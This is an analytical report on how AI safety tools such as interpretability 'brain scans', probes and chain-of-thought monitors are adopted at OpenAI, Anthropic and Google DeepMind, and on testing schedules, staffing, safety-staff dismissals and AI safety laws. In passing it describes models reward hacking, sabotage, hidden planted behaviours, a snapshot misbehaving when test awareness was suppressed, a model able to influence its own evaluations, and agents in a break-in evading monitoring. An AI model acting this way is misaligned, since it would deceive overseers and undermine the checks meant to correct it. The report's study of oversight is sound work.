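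Even people who value champions doubt that one is enough. *Beyond the Champion*, a book presented in Babson Thought & Action, draws on more than 600 interviews with innovators at companies including Corning, DuPont and GE, and concludes that companies can't rely on lone enthusiasts for innovation.

### Influence inside Google DeepMind

Schön was concerned with resistance to new inventions, but Neel Nanda, at Google DeepMind, was struck more by neglect. He told 80,000 Hours that he had been very wrong to think of a company as an efficient market, in which someone is already doing anything that makes money and nobody will allow anything that doesn't. Staff are busy, and generally nobody has the job of looking across the whole company for missed opportunities. A safety measure may have no opponents and still not happen for years because nobody has made it their job.

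Decisions in a large organisation are also spread among many people. Nanda, speaking about large organisations in general and not Google DeepMind specifically, said that one with more than about 1,000 people has to delegate. He said that different stakeholders protect different interests, busy decision makers listen to advisers, and important or disputed questions move up until they reach someone senior enough to settle them. A physician similarly told Meyer and Goes that hospital doctors asked for the latest equipment and boards asked how to pay for it, but the two groups rarely met, so administrators had to turn their demands into a budget.

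At Google DeepMind, a few senior people argue for safety measures to the rest of the company. Nanda named Anca Dragan and his own manager, Rohin Shah. He thinks Shah is influential largely because decision makers trust him as a technical adviser without an ideological agenda. Nanda wants the safety team to keep that trust by saying when a supposed danger is scaremongering, so that people listen when it reports a real one.

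Most safety researchers who have an impact at the company do so by supporting these advocates. They show that a technique works, reduce its cost, measure its side effects or write the code. This arrangement resembles Witte's pairing of expertise and power, although Nanda's senior advocates are experts too. These advocates influence decisions mainly by giving advice, so they may have less formal power than Witte's promoters.

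Nanda's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, raised a more sceptical view from Beth Barnes, METR's founder. As Wiblin recounted it, many technical people join AI companies hoping to influence management's decisions, but this requires a specialised skill in talking to everyone and building consensus, and researchers spend most of their time on research. Nanda saw some truth in this but replied that most researchers don't need the skill if they work for someone who has it.

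Nanda also looks for allies who want a technique for their own reasons. One of his examples is monitoring a model's chain of thought for reward hacking, where the model gets a high score in training without doing the task properly. Reward hacking makes products worse, so colleagues with no particular interest in catastrophic risk may want the monitor. Once it is running, the safety team has data, working infrastructure and a precedent. Adding a check for sabotage is then a small change to an existing system, which is much easier to get accepted than a new system.

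Such an alliance can also shape the tool in ways its designers didn't intend. A product team that wants to catch cheating on programming tasks may not pay to monitor tasks where cheating is rare, even if sabotage there would be dangerous. If the team fixes the cheating another way, it may stop paying for the monitor. The safety researchers would then need another sponsor, though they would have a working system to show.

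Nanda recommends that researchers outside the company try to convince its safety team. The team can work directly with the models and knows which evaluations matter to the people in charge of Gemini, including some that aren't public. He suggests contacting a recent recruit, who has time to read the work and can pass it on to someone like Nanda if it looks promising. He also praises METR and Redwood Research for talking to developers' staff throughout a project instead of trying to get their attention at the end. An outsider's tool may therefore need several champions in succession, any of whom can drop it.

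Nanda's account is useful because he has tried to get tools adopted himself, but it has some of the weaknesses of the older champion studies. He was speaking publicly about his own employer and praising his own manager. He didn't describe a release that Shah or Dragan had changed, or compare the techniques they supported with similar ones they didn't support.

### Amodei's case for interpretability

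Dario Amodei has more formal power than the advocates Nanda describes, because he is one of the two people at Anthropic who decide on releases. In April 2025 he made a public case for interpretability in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, which describes a "brain scan" for AI models that would probably find a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. Developers would scan a model, correct it and scan it again, as a doctor might scan a patient before and after treatment.

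He set Anthropic the goal that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also wrote that the company was "doubling down" on the research and investing in interpretability start-ups. He urged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into the field, and warned them that Anthropic would try to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage, especially in industries where customers need explanations for decisions. Anthropic therefore has both business and safety reasons to fund the research, which is the kind of mix of support that Nanda recommends.

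Amodei said he would "bet strongly" that interpretability could reliably diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. But he thought extremely capable AI might arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. The 2027 goal therefore reflected what he thought safety required, though his forecast suggested that full success would probably come later.

| Aim in April 2025 | What followed by late 2026 |
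|---|---|
| Reliably detect most model problems by 2027 | Not demonstrated. In AuditBench's tests on models with planted behaviours, an AI investigator did best with tools that only prompt the model |
| Perform and formalise "brain scans" as a key part of testing the most capable models | Partly done. Anthropic has published white-box results for several models since September 2025, but the system cards for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 name no result that would have delayed release |
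| More investment by Google DeepMind and OpenAI | Mixed. Google DeepMind's team gave up on almost complete reverse-engineering in favour of practical tasks, and OpenAI brought in Goodfire to study uses of interpretability in training |

The first aim is hard to check because Amodei didn't define "reliably" or "most". A tool that finds each problem 60 per cent of the time will on average find most of them. But if a model has ten problems and the tool's chances of finding them are independent, the tool will find all ten only about 0.6 per cent of the time. Someone deciding on a release would care most about the problems it missed. Researchers can count the misses if they planted the problems themselves, but nobody knows how many problems an ordinary model has.

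It is also unclear how much the essay changed. Amodei wrote that Anthropic's founders had made interpretability central to the company's direction from the beginning. Nanda, a former employee, was about the fourth person to join the interpretability team, and by 2025 he said it had more than 25 people. The hidden-objective experiment, which Amodei mentions in the essay, was already finished. The white-box assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5 five months later could have happened without the essay, but it probably depended on years of funding from people who believed in the research. None of this shows that the essay caused OpenAI or Google DeepMind to do anything.

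### Designers with authority

Chris Olah combines the roles of tool designer and champion with decision authority more than anyone else in this history. According to Amodei, Olah was one of the first to try to understand neural networks systematically from the inside, first at Google, then at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he co-founded. There he could help set the company's direction as well as do the research. Anthropic was the first company known to use these methods in a pre-release audit of a frontier model.

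Olah's authority may not fully explain why his methods entered release decisions at Anthropic, because the methods also changed. Amodei dates the field's early period, when it concentrated on image models, to 2014–2020, and the techniques that Anthropic used on Sonnet 4.5 came later. Olah's career shows that a designer with authority can give a method many years to mature, but not whether his methods would have entered release decisions at Google or OpenAI if he had stayed.

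Other designers have less power. Nanda joined Google DeepMind expecting to be an individual researcher and took over the team when its leader stepped down a few months later. He can decide what the team works on, but he needs other people's agreement to put a technique into Gemini. At Anthropic, Samuel Bowman helped test the auditing method and was the auditor who caught the planted saboteurs, but he too would have to persuade someone else to stop a release.

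These cases suggest that designers contribute knowledge of what a tool measures, when it fails and how much confidence its results deserve. Someone with authority can supply engineers, computing time, access to a model before release and a place for the results in the decision procedure. The probe work at Google and Anthropic needed both, since in each case more people worked on deploying probes than on designing them. A researcher can also tell a tool's champion about its limits. Olah commented on drafts of Amodei's essay. In it, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in one medium-sized model but that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, which would mean the researchers had found at most about 3 per cent of them.

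### Tools that lose their sponsor

A case at Google DeepMind resembles one of SAPPHO's pairs. Nanda's team tried both sparse autoencoders and probes for detecting harmful requests, then gave the autoencoders a lower priority while probes went into Gemini. The tools' performance and cost can explain the difference, but the company and the team's leader cannot, because they were the same in both cases. This agrees with Meyer and Goes's finding that the equipment's own characteristics mattered most in hospitals.

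This comparison covers only one pair of tools, and the team that built them also decided which to pursue. A stronger study would compare many such pairs across several developers, include tools that never got beyond a research team, and record who supported each tool before anyone knew whether the company would use it. Nanda and Amodei each describe their own company, so their accounts can't replace such a study.

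A tool can also stay in use when its sponsor changes, as Petri did when Anthropic handed it to Meridian Labs. OpenAI's capability evaluations may be another example. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, the team most closely associated with those evaluations, in July 2026, which OpenAI denies. In August, OpenAI assessed GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability. If the report is right, the evaluations continued without the team, possibly because OpenAI's safety framework still required it to classify the model's capabilities. A written rule may keep a tool in use after its champion leaves, provided that someone still has the skill to run it properly.

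### Authority behind a weak tool

A champion's rank and persistence can get a tool adopted whether or not it works well. The hospital study can't show how often this happens, because Meyer and Goes measured how far each hospital went in adopting the equipment, not whether patients benefited. SAPPHO's main measure was commercial success, which is also a poor guide to whether a safety test is accurate.

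An executive who overestimates a tool can do harm with it. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a new model is deceptive, and a white-box test catches 30 per cent of deceptive models and never raises a false alarm. After a clean result, the chance that the model is deceptive is still about 7 per cent. An executive who believes the test catches 90 per cent would put it at about 1 per cent, and would be much more likely to approve the release than one who knows the true rate. In this example, the tool's designers could prevent the mistake by showing decision-makers the 30 per cent figure next to the clean result.

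A weak tool can also gain influence because executives need an answer and have nothing better. For example, Anthropic relied mainly on a small staff survey to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed the company's AI research threshold. Nobody had to campaign for the survey, because the procedure required a decision and the usual tests could no longer support one.

Amodei was more careful than this objection might suggest. His essay argued against laws requiring developers to perform "brain scans", because the methods were so immature that it wasn't clear what a law should specify. He preferred requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release, so that outsiders could judge whether a developer was relying too heavily on a weak method. However, this caution was about what governments should require, and it doesn't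 show how much weight he gives interpretability results in his own release decisions.

### Designers who assess their own tools

Designers know a tool's limits best, but its success also brings them publications, funding and influence inside the company. The published work on probes shows small signs of this incentive. Kramár and colleagues claimed to have outperformed every language model they tried, and Anthropic gave a headline figure for the drop in refusals. Both claims looked weaker when compared with the researchers' own detailed results.

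In both cases, readers could correct the claim because the researchers had published the underlying numbers. An executive who sees only a summary can't make that correction. A developer could reduce this problem by having someone other than the tool's designers test it on cases the designers haven't seen, and by giving decision makers the error rates along with the main result.

Designers sometimes publish disappointing results about their own tools, as Nanda's team did with sparse autoencoders. But the team also had probes, which worked better on the same kind of problem, so its members could abandon one tool without giving up their field or their place in the company. A designer whose job depends on a single tool would find it harder to publish such results.

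## Time, staffing, reporting lines and dissent

A designer willing to report a bad result still has to get it before the launch. That takes testing time, computing power, colleagues to run the tool and a manager who passes the result on. Most public evidence about these conditions concerns OpenAI, partly because many of its former staff have spoken publicly. There is less evidence about Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so the amount of criticism is a poor guide to which company has worse conditions.

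### Testing time

A tight schedule hurts new tools more than old ones. Suppose a new tool takes ten days to adapt to a model, three to run and two to interpret. That work fits easily into a six-month schedule but not a one-week one, whereas a test that engineers have already automated may take only a day.

Members of OpenAI's safety team said the company had pressed them to fit their tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic harm into a single week before its launch in May 2024, according to a Washington Post report relayed in Futurism's *Whistleblowers Say OpenAI Broke Promise to Rigorously Test AI for Danger*. Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began* says the company sent invitations to the launch party before those tests began. Executives could still have cancelled the party, but the invitations made a delay more awkward.

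A spokesperson said OpenAI "didn't cut corners" but admitted that the launch had been stressful for staff. A member of the preparedness team, which ran the tests, said dry runs had left enough time, though the work was squeezed and the company was rethinking its approach. The tight schedule is well evidenced because someone defending the tests confirmed it. The team managed because of the dry runs, an advantage it would not have had with a tool that nobody had rehearsed.

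In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's testers now had days, sometimes less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* reports that one current tester called this reckless and that some researchers said OpenAI no longer tested rigorously for risks such as biological weapons. OpenAI pointed to automated tools and to its tests of near-final models. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the company's safety practices were still "really rigorous" and that it wasn't very fair to say testing had been reduced.

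Both sides may be partly right. Automation lets staff do more in a week than they could in 2023, so OpenAI lost less testing than the change from six months to a few days suggests. But automation saves less time in trials with human participants or in attacks by outside experts. The claim that the tests became less thorough rests mostly on anonymous accounts.

Testing a near-final version gives staff more time, but the model may change afterwards. OpenAI did this with its reasoning model o1. In a CNBC interview reported by NBC Los Angeles, Johannes Heidecke, then OpenAI's head of safety systems, argued that the later changes were too minor to cause a significant jump in intelligence, but acknowledged that OpenAI could have explained the difference between the versions more clearly. His argument is reasonable for capability evaluations but weaker for alignment evaluations, since an earlier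 snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more than the final model when Anthropic suppressed its awareness of being tested. A developer could repeat a small, fast subset of the tests on the final version and investigate any difference in the results.

Some tests are inherently slow, such as fine-tuning a model to be as dangerous as possible and then measuring what it can do. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised the company for quietly dropping a promise to test models fine-tuned in this way when it revised its safety framework in April 2025. Although OpenAI had dropped the general promise, it later ran such a test on gpt-oss.

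Documentation can fall behind too. OpenAI released its Deep Research tool weeks before publishing the tool's safety report, and released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. In mid-April 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro was already available, but Google had still not published a safety report for it. When a report is late, outsiders can't tell whether the tests were late too.

### Schedules in 2026

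The pace increased further in 2026. In a July memo, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that the company was training models much more often, that the time between releases had shrunk as a result, and that this made safety harder to coordinate than ever. Wired saw the memo, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) quotes it. The memo is good evidence because a senior executive was describing the problem to his own staff.

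OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra four weeks after concluding that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. California's lawsuit, as quoted by ITPro, alleges an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". In November, OpenAI said its stricter safety requirements were slowing its releases.

Anthropic's schedule was no slower, with system cards published for at least seven models between February and July 2026, or about one a month. Before wider internal use of Claude Mythos Preview, it reportedly set aside 24 hours for alignment tests. METR's time-horizon measurement typically takes one to two weeks, too long for such a window. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic disclosed that staff under time pressure had used the model to debug the infrastructure for its own evaluations. It noted the risk that a misaligned model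 could influence the tests meant to measure it.

Neel Nanda gives the best available account of Google DeepMind. The early work he describes on safeguards for Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how an early warning can give a developer months to prepare a new tool, time it would never have during a launch.

### Staff and computing power

Safety researchers need the same chips that colleagues use to train new models and serve customers. A manager can therefore approve a tool without giving its designers enough chips to run it on the company's largest models.

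In 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It publicly promised the team 20 per cent of its computing power over four years, according to Digi24's *OpenAI dizolvă echipa concentrată pe riscurile pe termen lung ale AI*. When Leike resigned in May 2024, he wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and sometimes struggled to get enough computing power for its research. OpenAI closed the team the same week.

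Leike's account is first-hand, though he was leaving after a long disagreement with management. Obsolete cites a separate Fortune report that the team never got the computing power it had been promised. OpenAI's leaders replied that they had more to do and, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), that the company was willing to delay releases over safety concerns. This reply does not address the complaint about computing power. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* reports that in August 2024 Sam Altman reaffirmed a pledge of at least 20 per cent of computing resources for safety measures. "Safety measures" could include filters on products already on sale, so OpenAI could keep the pledge without giving more to long-term research.

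The size of the original promise is also unclear. OpenAI's 2023 announcement referred to the computing power it had "secured to date". If OpenAI had 100 units at the time and tripled its capacity every year, it would have 2,700 units after three years. A fifth of the original capacity would be 20 units, or 0.7 per cent of the new total, whereas a fifth of the new capacity would be 540. Without published allocations, outsiders can't check whether OpenAI kept the promise under either reading.

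Computing power is easier to get once executives want a tool for an immediate problem. For instance, OpenAI accepted the extra computing power required to monitor Astra because it needed the monitoring to keep using the model. This is weak evidence of how much computing power it would give a researcher whose method might become useful in two years.

Safety staff are as scarce as chips. By May 2024, eight employees known for their safety concerns had recently left OpenAI, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. Of the ten people who had contributed to a Superalignment grants announcement five months earlier, excluding administrative and communications staff, only three remained. When such staff leave, a company loses the people who know how its tools work. Rivals may gain, as Anthropic did when John Schulman, who had led alignment work at OpenAI, joined in August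 2024.

Google and Anthropic found enough engineers to put probes into service, but these successes don't show how often either company refuses a safety team's request for engineers or chips. Nobody at either company has publicly complained about resources as specifically as Leike did, and neither company publishes what resources its safety teams receive.

### Who led preparedness at OpenAI

A tool's designer can spend months convincing a manager to adopt it, and the manager may then change jobs. OpenAI's preparedness work, which covers the capability evaluations used to assign its High and Critical ratings, has had at least three heads since 2023, and none held the job for a full year.

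| Period | Who led the work | How the period ended |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 to July 2024 | Aleksander Mądry | OpenAI moved him to research on AI reasoning |
| July 2024 to spring 2025 | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, with Tejal Patwardhan managing daily operations | Candela moved to a team working on healthcare |
| Spring 2025 to February 2026 | Several teams, with Sandhini Agarwal in charge of governance in April 2025 | Altman advertised the post in December 2025 |
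| February to July 2026 | Dylan Scandinaro, hired from Anthropic | He moved to work on self-improving AI |
| Since the end of July 2026 | Separate leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement, all under Saachi Jain | Still in place in August 2026 |

The names and dates are mostly well documented, because they come from company statements and public posts as well as press reports. OpenAI told CNBC that Mądry would still work on core safety in his new role, according to another NBC Los Angeles report. It offered $550,000 plus equity for the post that Scandinaro took, according to Mint's *'Things to move fast'*, and this offer suggests that it considered the job important. OpenAI disputes that the July 2026 change amounts to disbanding the team, but agrees that separate leaders are now responsible for the main risk areas.

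The effect of this turnover on the tests is much less certain. A former employee told Obsolete that information about safety procedures was so "siloed" that they could never tell what the company had promised or who was working on it. In such a company, a tool's designer might not know whom to convince. But this is one anonymous account, and even after the latest change, OpenAI's evaluations led to a pause in August 2026.

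Jared Kaplan took over from Sam McCandlish as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer in October 2024. Both are co-founders, which suggests continuity, but this is a single post, and the managers under it may have changed more often.

### A central safety team or staff spread across teams

The reorganisations at OpenAI reflect a disagreement about where safety staff should sit within the company. In July 2026 Heidecke left after two years as head of safety systems, and the safety teams began reporting to Mia Glaese in her new role as vice-president of research and safety. This was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*).

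Chen's reason was that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions", according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. A safety researcher who works beside the people training a model can run a tool on early checkpoints and suggest a fix while it is still easy to make. The Next Web adds that a central team can become a place where warnings get filed and nobody acts on them.

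Critics of splitting safety staff across product teams told Axios in 2024 that a dedicated team is the best way to secure resources and a role in decisions. A dedicated team also makes someone accountable. If specialists in biology, cybersecurity and alignment each report to a different product manager, each may consider their own risk tolerable, and nobody has to assess the combined risk. A specialist may also hesitate to delay a launch if the manager who wants it decides whether she is promoted.

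By 2024, Google and Meta had also dispersed their safety and responsibility staff, and like OpenAI they argued that the work should happen throughout the company. Nanda describes a mixture at Google DeepMind, where a safety team develops techniques and senior members argue for them elsewhere in the company. At Anthropic, specialists draft the Risk Reports and one named officer has a say in approving them. These arrangements suggest that a developer can put the people who run tools close to the engineers and still make a separate person accountable for the overall result.

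No public evidence compares releases under the two structures. Astra's August pause shows that dispersed staff, or someone above them, could still stop work. OpenAI hasn't said who made that decision, so the pause is weak support for either side.

### The 2026 dismissals

Tools also depend on employees who are willing to say that a result is bad or that a monitor doesn't work. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three of its safety staff, and their case has become the main public dispute about how safe it is for employees to raise such problems.

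The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed three safety team members, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for the METR researchers investigating the Hugging Face break-in. Balesni had also worked on the investigation, and Wang was a programme manager on the safety team, according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. A week after that report, the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, along with their accounts of what the company had told them.

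| | Reason the employee says OpenAI gave | Employee's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, given verbally and without details | Talking to METR was his job. He believes OpenAI fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations, with an implication that he had leaked intellectual property | He never shared any, and he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it |
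| Wang | Accessing an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. She told an executive when she opened a sensitive email by accident |

In the letter, the three also say they communicated with outsiders "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They deny being the source of a September article in The Information about Astra's monitorability.

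OpenAI says an investigation found that all three had violated clear policies on sensitive information. In a statement, it refers to "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" and denies ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns (The Indian Express, 2026). It told NPR that each had broken the rules more than once and that the violations went beyond work with an outside evaluator (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). METR declined to comment.

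Outsiders can't decide between these accounts. OpenAI hasn't published its findings and says it generally keeps employment matters private, which is a common reason for silence. The former employees have reputations to protect, but they gave specific accounts that documents could disprove. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, a post on the blog thezvi, reports that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, partly because of OpenAI's history. In 2024, for instance, OpenAI reportedly dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner for leaking, but he says the real reason was that he had taken security concerns to the board. That history is grounds for suspicion but doesn't show what happened in 2026.

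The dismissals could discourage contact with assessors whatever the true reason for them. Suppose five engineers know that a monitor is failing, and each has a 40 per cent chance of mentioning it to an assessor. The assessor then has a 92 per cent chance of hearing about it. If news of a dismissal lowers each engineer's chance to 10 per cent, the assessor's chance falls to 41 per cent. Clear rules would reduce this effect, and the letter asks OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations "so that no one has to guess".

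The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a pretext to end its work with METR, but that hasn't happened. METR and Redwood published their review of OpenAI's monitors on 22 October, and OpenAI included METR in its November agreements, which set out procedures for discussions between employees and assessors. The agreements restrict whom some assessors can speak to, but the dismissals may not be the cause. In a post that thezvi quotes, Balesni recalls that assessors were already negotiating over small improvements in access during his last week at the company.

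### Channels for raising concerns

Developers publish some rules meant to protect employees who object. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 directs staff who suspect a violation to the company's Raising Concerns Policy and says OpenAI will investigate. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 committed the company to letting staff report possible violations anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, protecting them from retaliation, and sending any report about the officer to the board. Google DeepMind's staff fall under Alphabet's code of conduct, which forbids retaliation and offers a helpline but isn't specific to AI safety.

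These channels cover policy violations. An employee who thinks that a test is too easy, or that a promising tool should get two engineers, may have no violation to report. OpenAI also has a more general email address for reporting "friction", which senior leaders read. NDTV Profit's *Blocked At Work?* reports that Altman or Greg Brockman, the company's president, sometimes step in. Former staff credit the address with changes such as a parking scheme, but a former team leader said the complaints were highly disruptive for teams that were already short-staffed. A safety researcher could use it to get past an obstructive manager, but it exists mainly to remove delays, and people who raise safety objections usually want a delay.

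Executives can also hear an objection and change nothing, as OpenAI's did when two employees warned them that nobody was properly monitoring the company's newest models during testing.

Employees can speak publicly if internal routes fail, though at OpenAI this once could cost staff their equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left in 2024, said he had given up equity to be free to criticise the company. Altman said that in May 2024 OpenAI removed clauses that had required silence from staff and allowed it to revoke their stock options. Public dissent is now fairly common. More than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 calling for slower development, and a researcher resigned from Anthropic that year with dire warnings about the technology.

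Limits on publishing research are harder to see and directly affect tool designers. *On closed-door AI safety research* collects accounts from all three developers. Leo Gao, at OpenAI, said that most of its research relevant to existential risk gets published, though he warned that his own freedom might not be typical. Adler said he had met resistance on several projects. The Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and that researchers there had to convince several colleagues before publishing. Two unnamed Anthropic researchers said they were largely free to publish but had to weigh the effort.

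Much work goes unpublished for lack of time or because it could help attackers, so the post makes only cautious claims about motives. Even so, an outside designer who can't see what a developer has tried may spend a year on a tool the developer already rejected for good reasons.

### Interviews at ordinary technology companies

Studies of staff who work on responsible AI, such as fairness and privacy, offer a comparison that doesn't depend on a few famous disputes. *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021) draws on interviews with 26 practitioners from 19 organisations, and *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 technology workers about putting ethical principles into products. Both used semi-structured interviews, in which researchers ask everyone about the same topics but follow up on individual answers.

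Rakova and colleagues found that organisations were mostly reactive, often acting after bad publicity. Much of the work fell to people who did it on top of their official jobs, and it counted for little in how their performance was measured. Ali and colleagues found three main barriers: product launches took priority, ethical results were hard to express in the metrics that managers rewarded, and frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships that staff relied on. As a result, people who raised problems took a personal risk, especially those from marginalised backgrounds.

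| Condition | Interview studies | Strongest evidence at frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Launches take priority over ethics work | Strong: Chen's memo and the preparedness employee's account of GPT-4o |
| Resources | Many people do the work in addition to their jobs | Moderate: Leike's account and Fortune's report, without published figures |
| Reorganisation | Staff lose relationships and knowledge | Strong on who moved, weak on the effect on tools |
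| Dissent | Individuals bear the risk of objecting | Strong that dismissals occurred, disputed on the reasons |

The agreement on launches and reorganisations makes it less likely that the complaints at OpenAI come only from a few bitter former employees. But both studies relied mainly on accounts from the people doing the work, who may blame the organisation when a manager had a sound reason to refuse. Neither study compared products that followed these workers' advice with products that didn't, so they can't show how much any barrier changed the outcome.

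Some of the barriers should be lower at frontier developers. Their safety teams are full-time and can be large, and a safety framework sets thresholds for capability tests that executives have already agreed to take seriously. But an alignment researcher with an ambiguous result about deception is in a position closer to that of Ali's interviewees. The personal risk of objecting is also different. A well-known safety researcher can often find work at a rival, as Schulman and Scandinaro did, but an employee with valuable equity may have far more to lose than someone at an ordinary company.

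## What laws and public commitments require

An employee who wants a bad test result to delay a launch has a stronger case if launching would break the law. In the invented test of 200 office tasks, a new model opened the forbidden folder 12 per cent of the time. A law could require the developer to run such a test, publish the result, or have an outsider check the work. It could also bar the release of any model that opens the folder more than 5 per cent of the time.

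No law described here sets such a limit. But three American states have passed laws that require large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, so a limit that a company sets for itself can become a legal duty.

### California, New York, Illinois and the European Union

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It covers any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Most of its duties apply only to large developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

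A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework describes how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and how it reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively internally. It covers catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in one incident. To count, the incident has to involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control.

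By the time a developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as this summary. Giving a model to someone mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment, so a developer can send an early version to an assessor before publishing anything.

SB 53 does not specify a test, a pass mark or a minimum testing time. The framework it requires must describe the company's approach to using third parties, but a company could apparently comply by explaining that it rarely uses them.

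The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats most of this wording. It also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services that can write further rules on reporting. Large developers may not operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement with that office.

Illinois added an annual independent audit requirement when it enacted SB 315 in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a significant step beyond the other two states. The bill passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

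The European Union's AI Act addresses testing more directly, requiring providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them using standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, and to document adversarial testing. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter gives examples of methods, including red-teaming and trials of how much a model helps people, but lets developers choose which to use. NPR describes outside evaluation under the Act as recommended, not required. But companies that sign the safety chapter must use qualified independent evaluators unless the new model is about as safe as one already assessed, or they have searched and found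 nobody suitable.

| | European Union | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | As in California, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Closely follows California |
| Required tests | Model evaluation, including adversarial testing | Assessments of catastrophic risk under the developer's own framework | As in California | As in California |
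| Required reports | Technical documentation; serious incidents | Framework; results at release; regular summaries of risk from internal use; critical incidents within 15 days | As in California, but incidents within 72 hours | As in New York, plus audit results |
| Method named | Examples in the code, none compulsory | None | None | None in the bill's summary |
| Who checks | European Commission, through its AI Office | Office of Emergency Services receives reports; Attorney General can sue | New office receives reports; Attorney General can sue | Independent auditor; state emergency agency and Attorney General receive incident reports |
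| Start | August 2025; Commission's enforcement powers from August 2026 | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; some duties, including the audit, from 1 January 2028 |

### How a company rule becomes a legal duty

Suppose a developer commits in its framework not to release a model that opens the forbidden folder in more than 5 per cent of tasks. If it releases the model that scored 12 per cent, California's Attorney General can sue it for breaking that commitment. If the framework requires only that executives consider the result, they can read it and then legally release the model.

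Developers can also change the rule. California gives them 30 days to publish a revised framework with their reasons, so a company could apparently drop the 5 per cent limit, release the model the next day and publish its reasons up to a month later. The change would be public, which may embarrass the company, but California does not have to approve it.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or 0.2 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company classified as large. New York can fine companies up to $3 million for repeat violations. These fines would not deter a company that expects to earn far more from an early launch, so any deterrence probably comes more from lawyers' caution and the risk of bad publicity.

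California and New York prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. An executive who knows that a system card leaves out a serious result therefore has a legal reason to correct it. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe and justify the redactions and keep the unredacted text for five years.

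California requires a developer to report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. The developer must also report a model that deceives it to evade monitoring, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Nobody is known to have been hurt in the Hugging Face break-in, so the duty to report it would have depended largely on whether the agents' behaviour counted as that kind of deception.

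SB 53 protects employees who work on these risks when they report a serious danger or a violation to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. It does not list outside assessors, so an engineer who tells only METR that a monitor is failing may not be protected. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway.

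### What an audit can establish

California and New York rely mainly on documents that developers write about themselves. Under Illinois SB 315, an auditor will check each year from 2028 whether a large developer has complied with the law. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this audit as a move towards independent verification.

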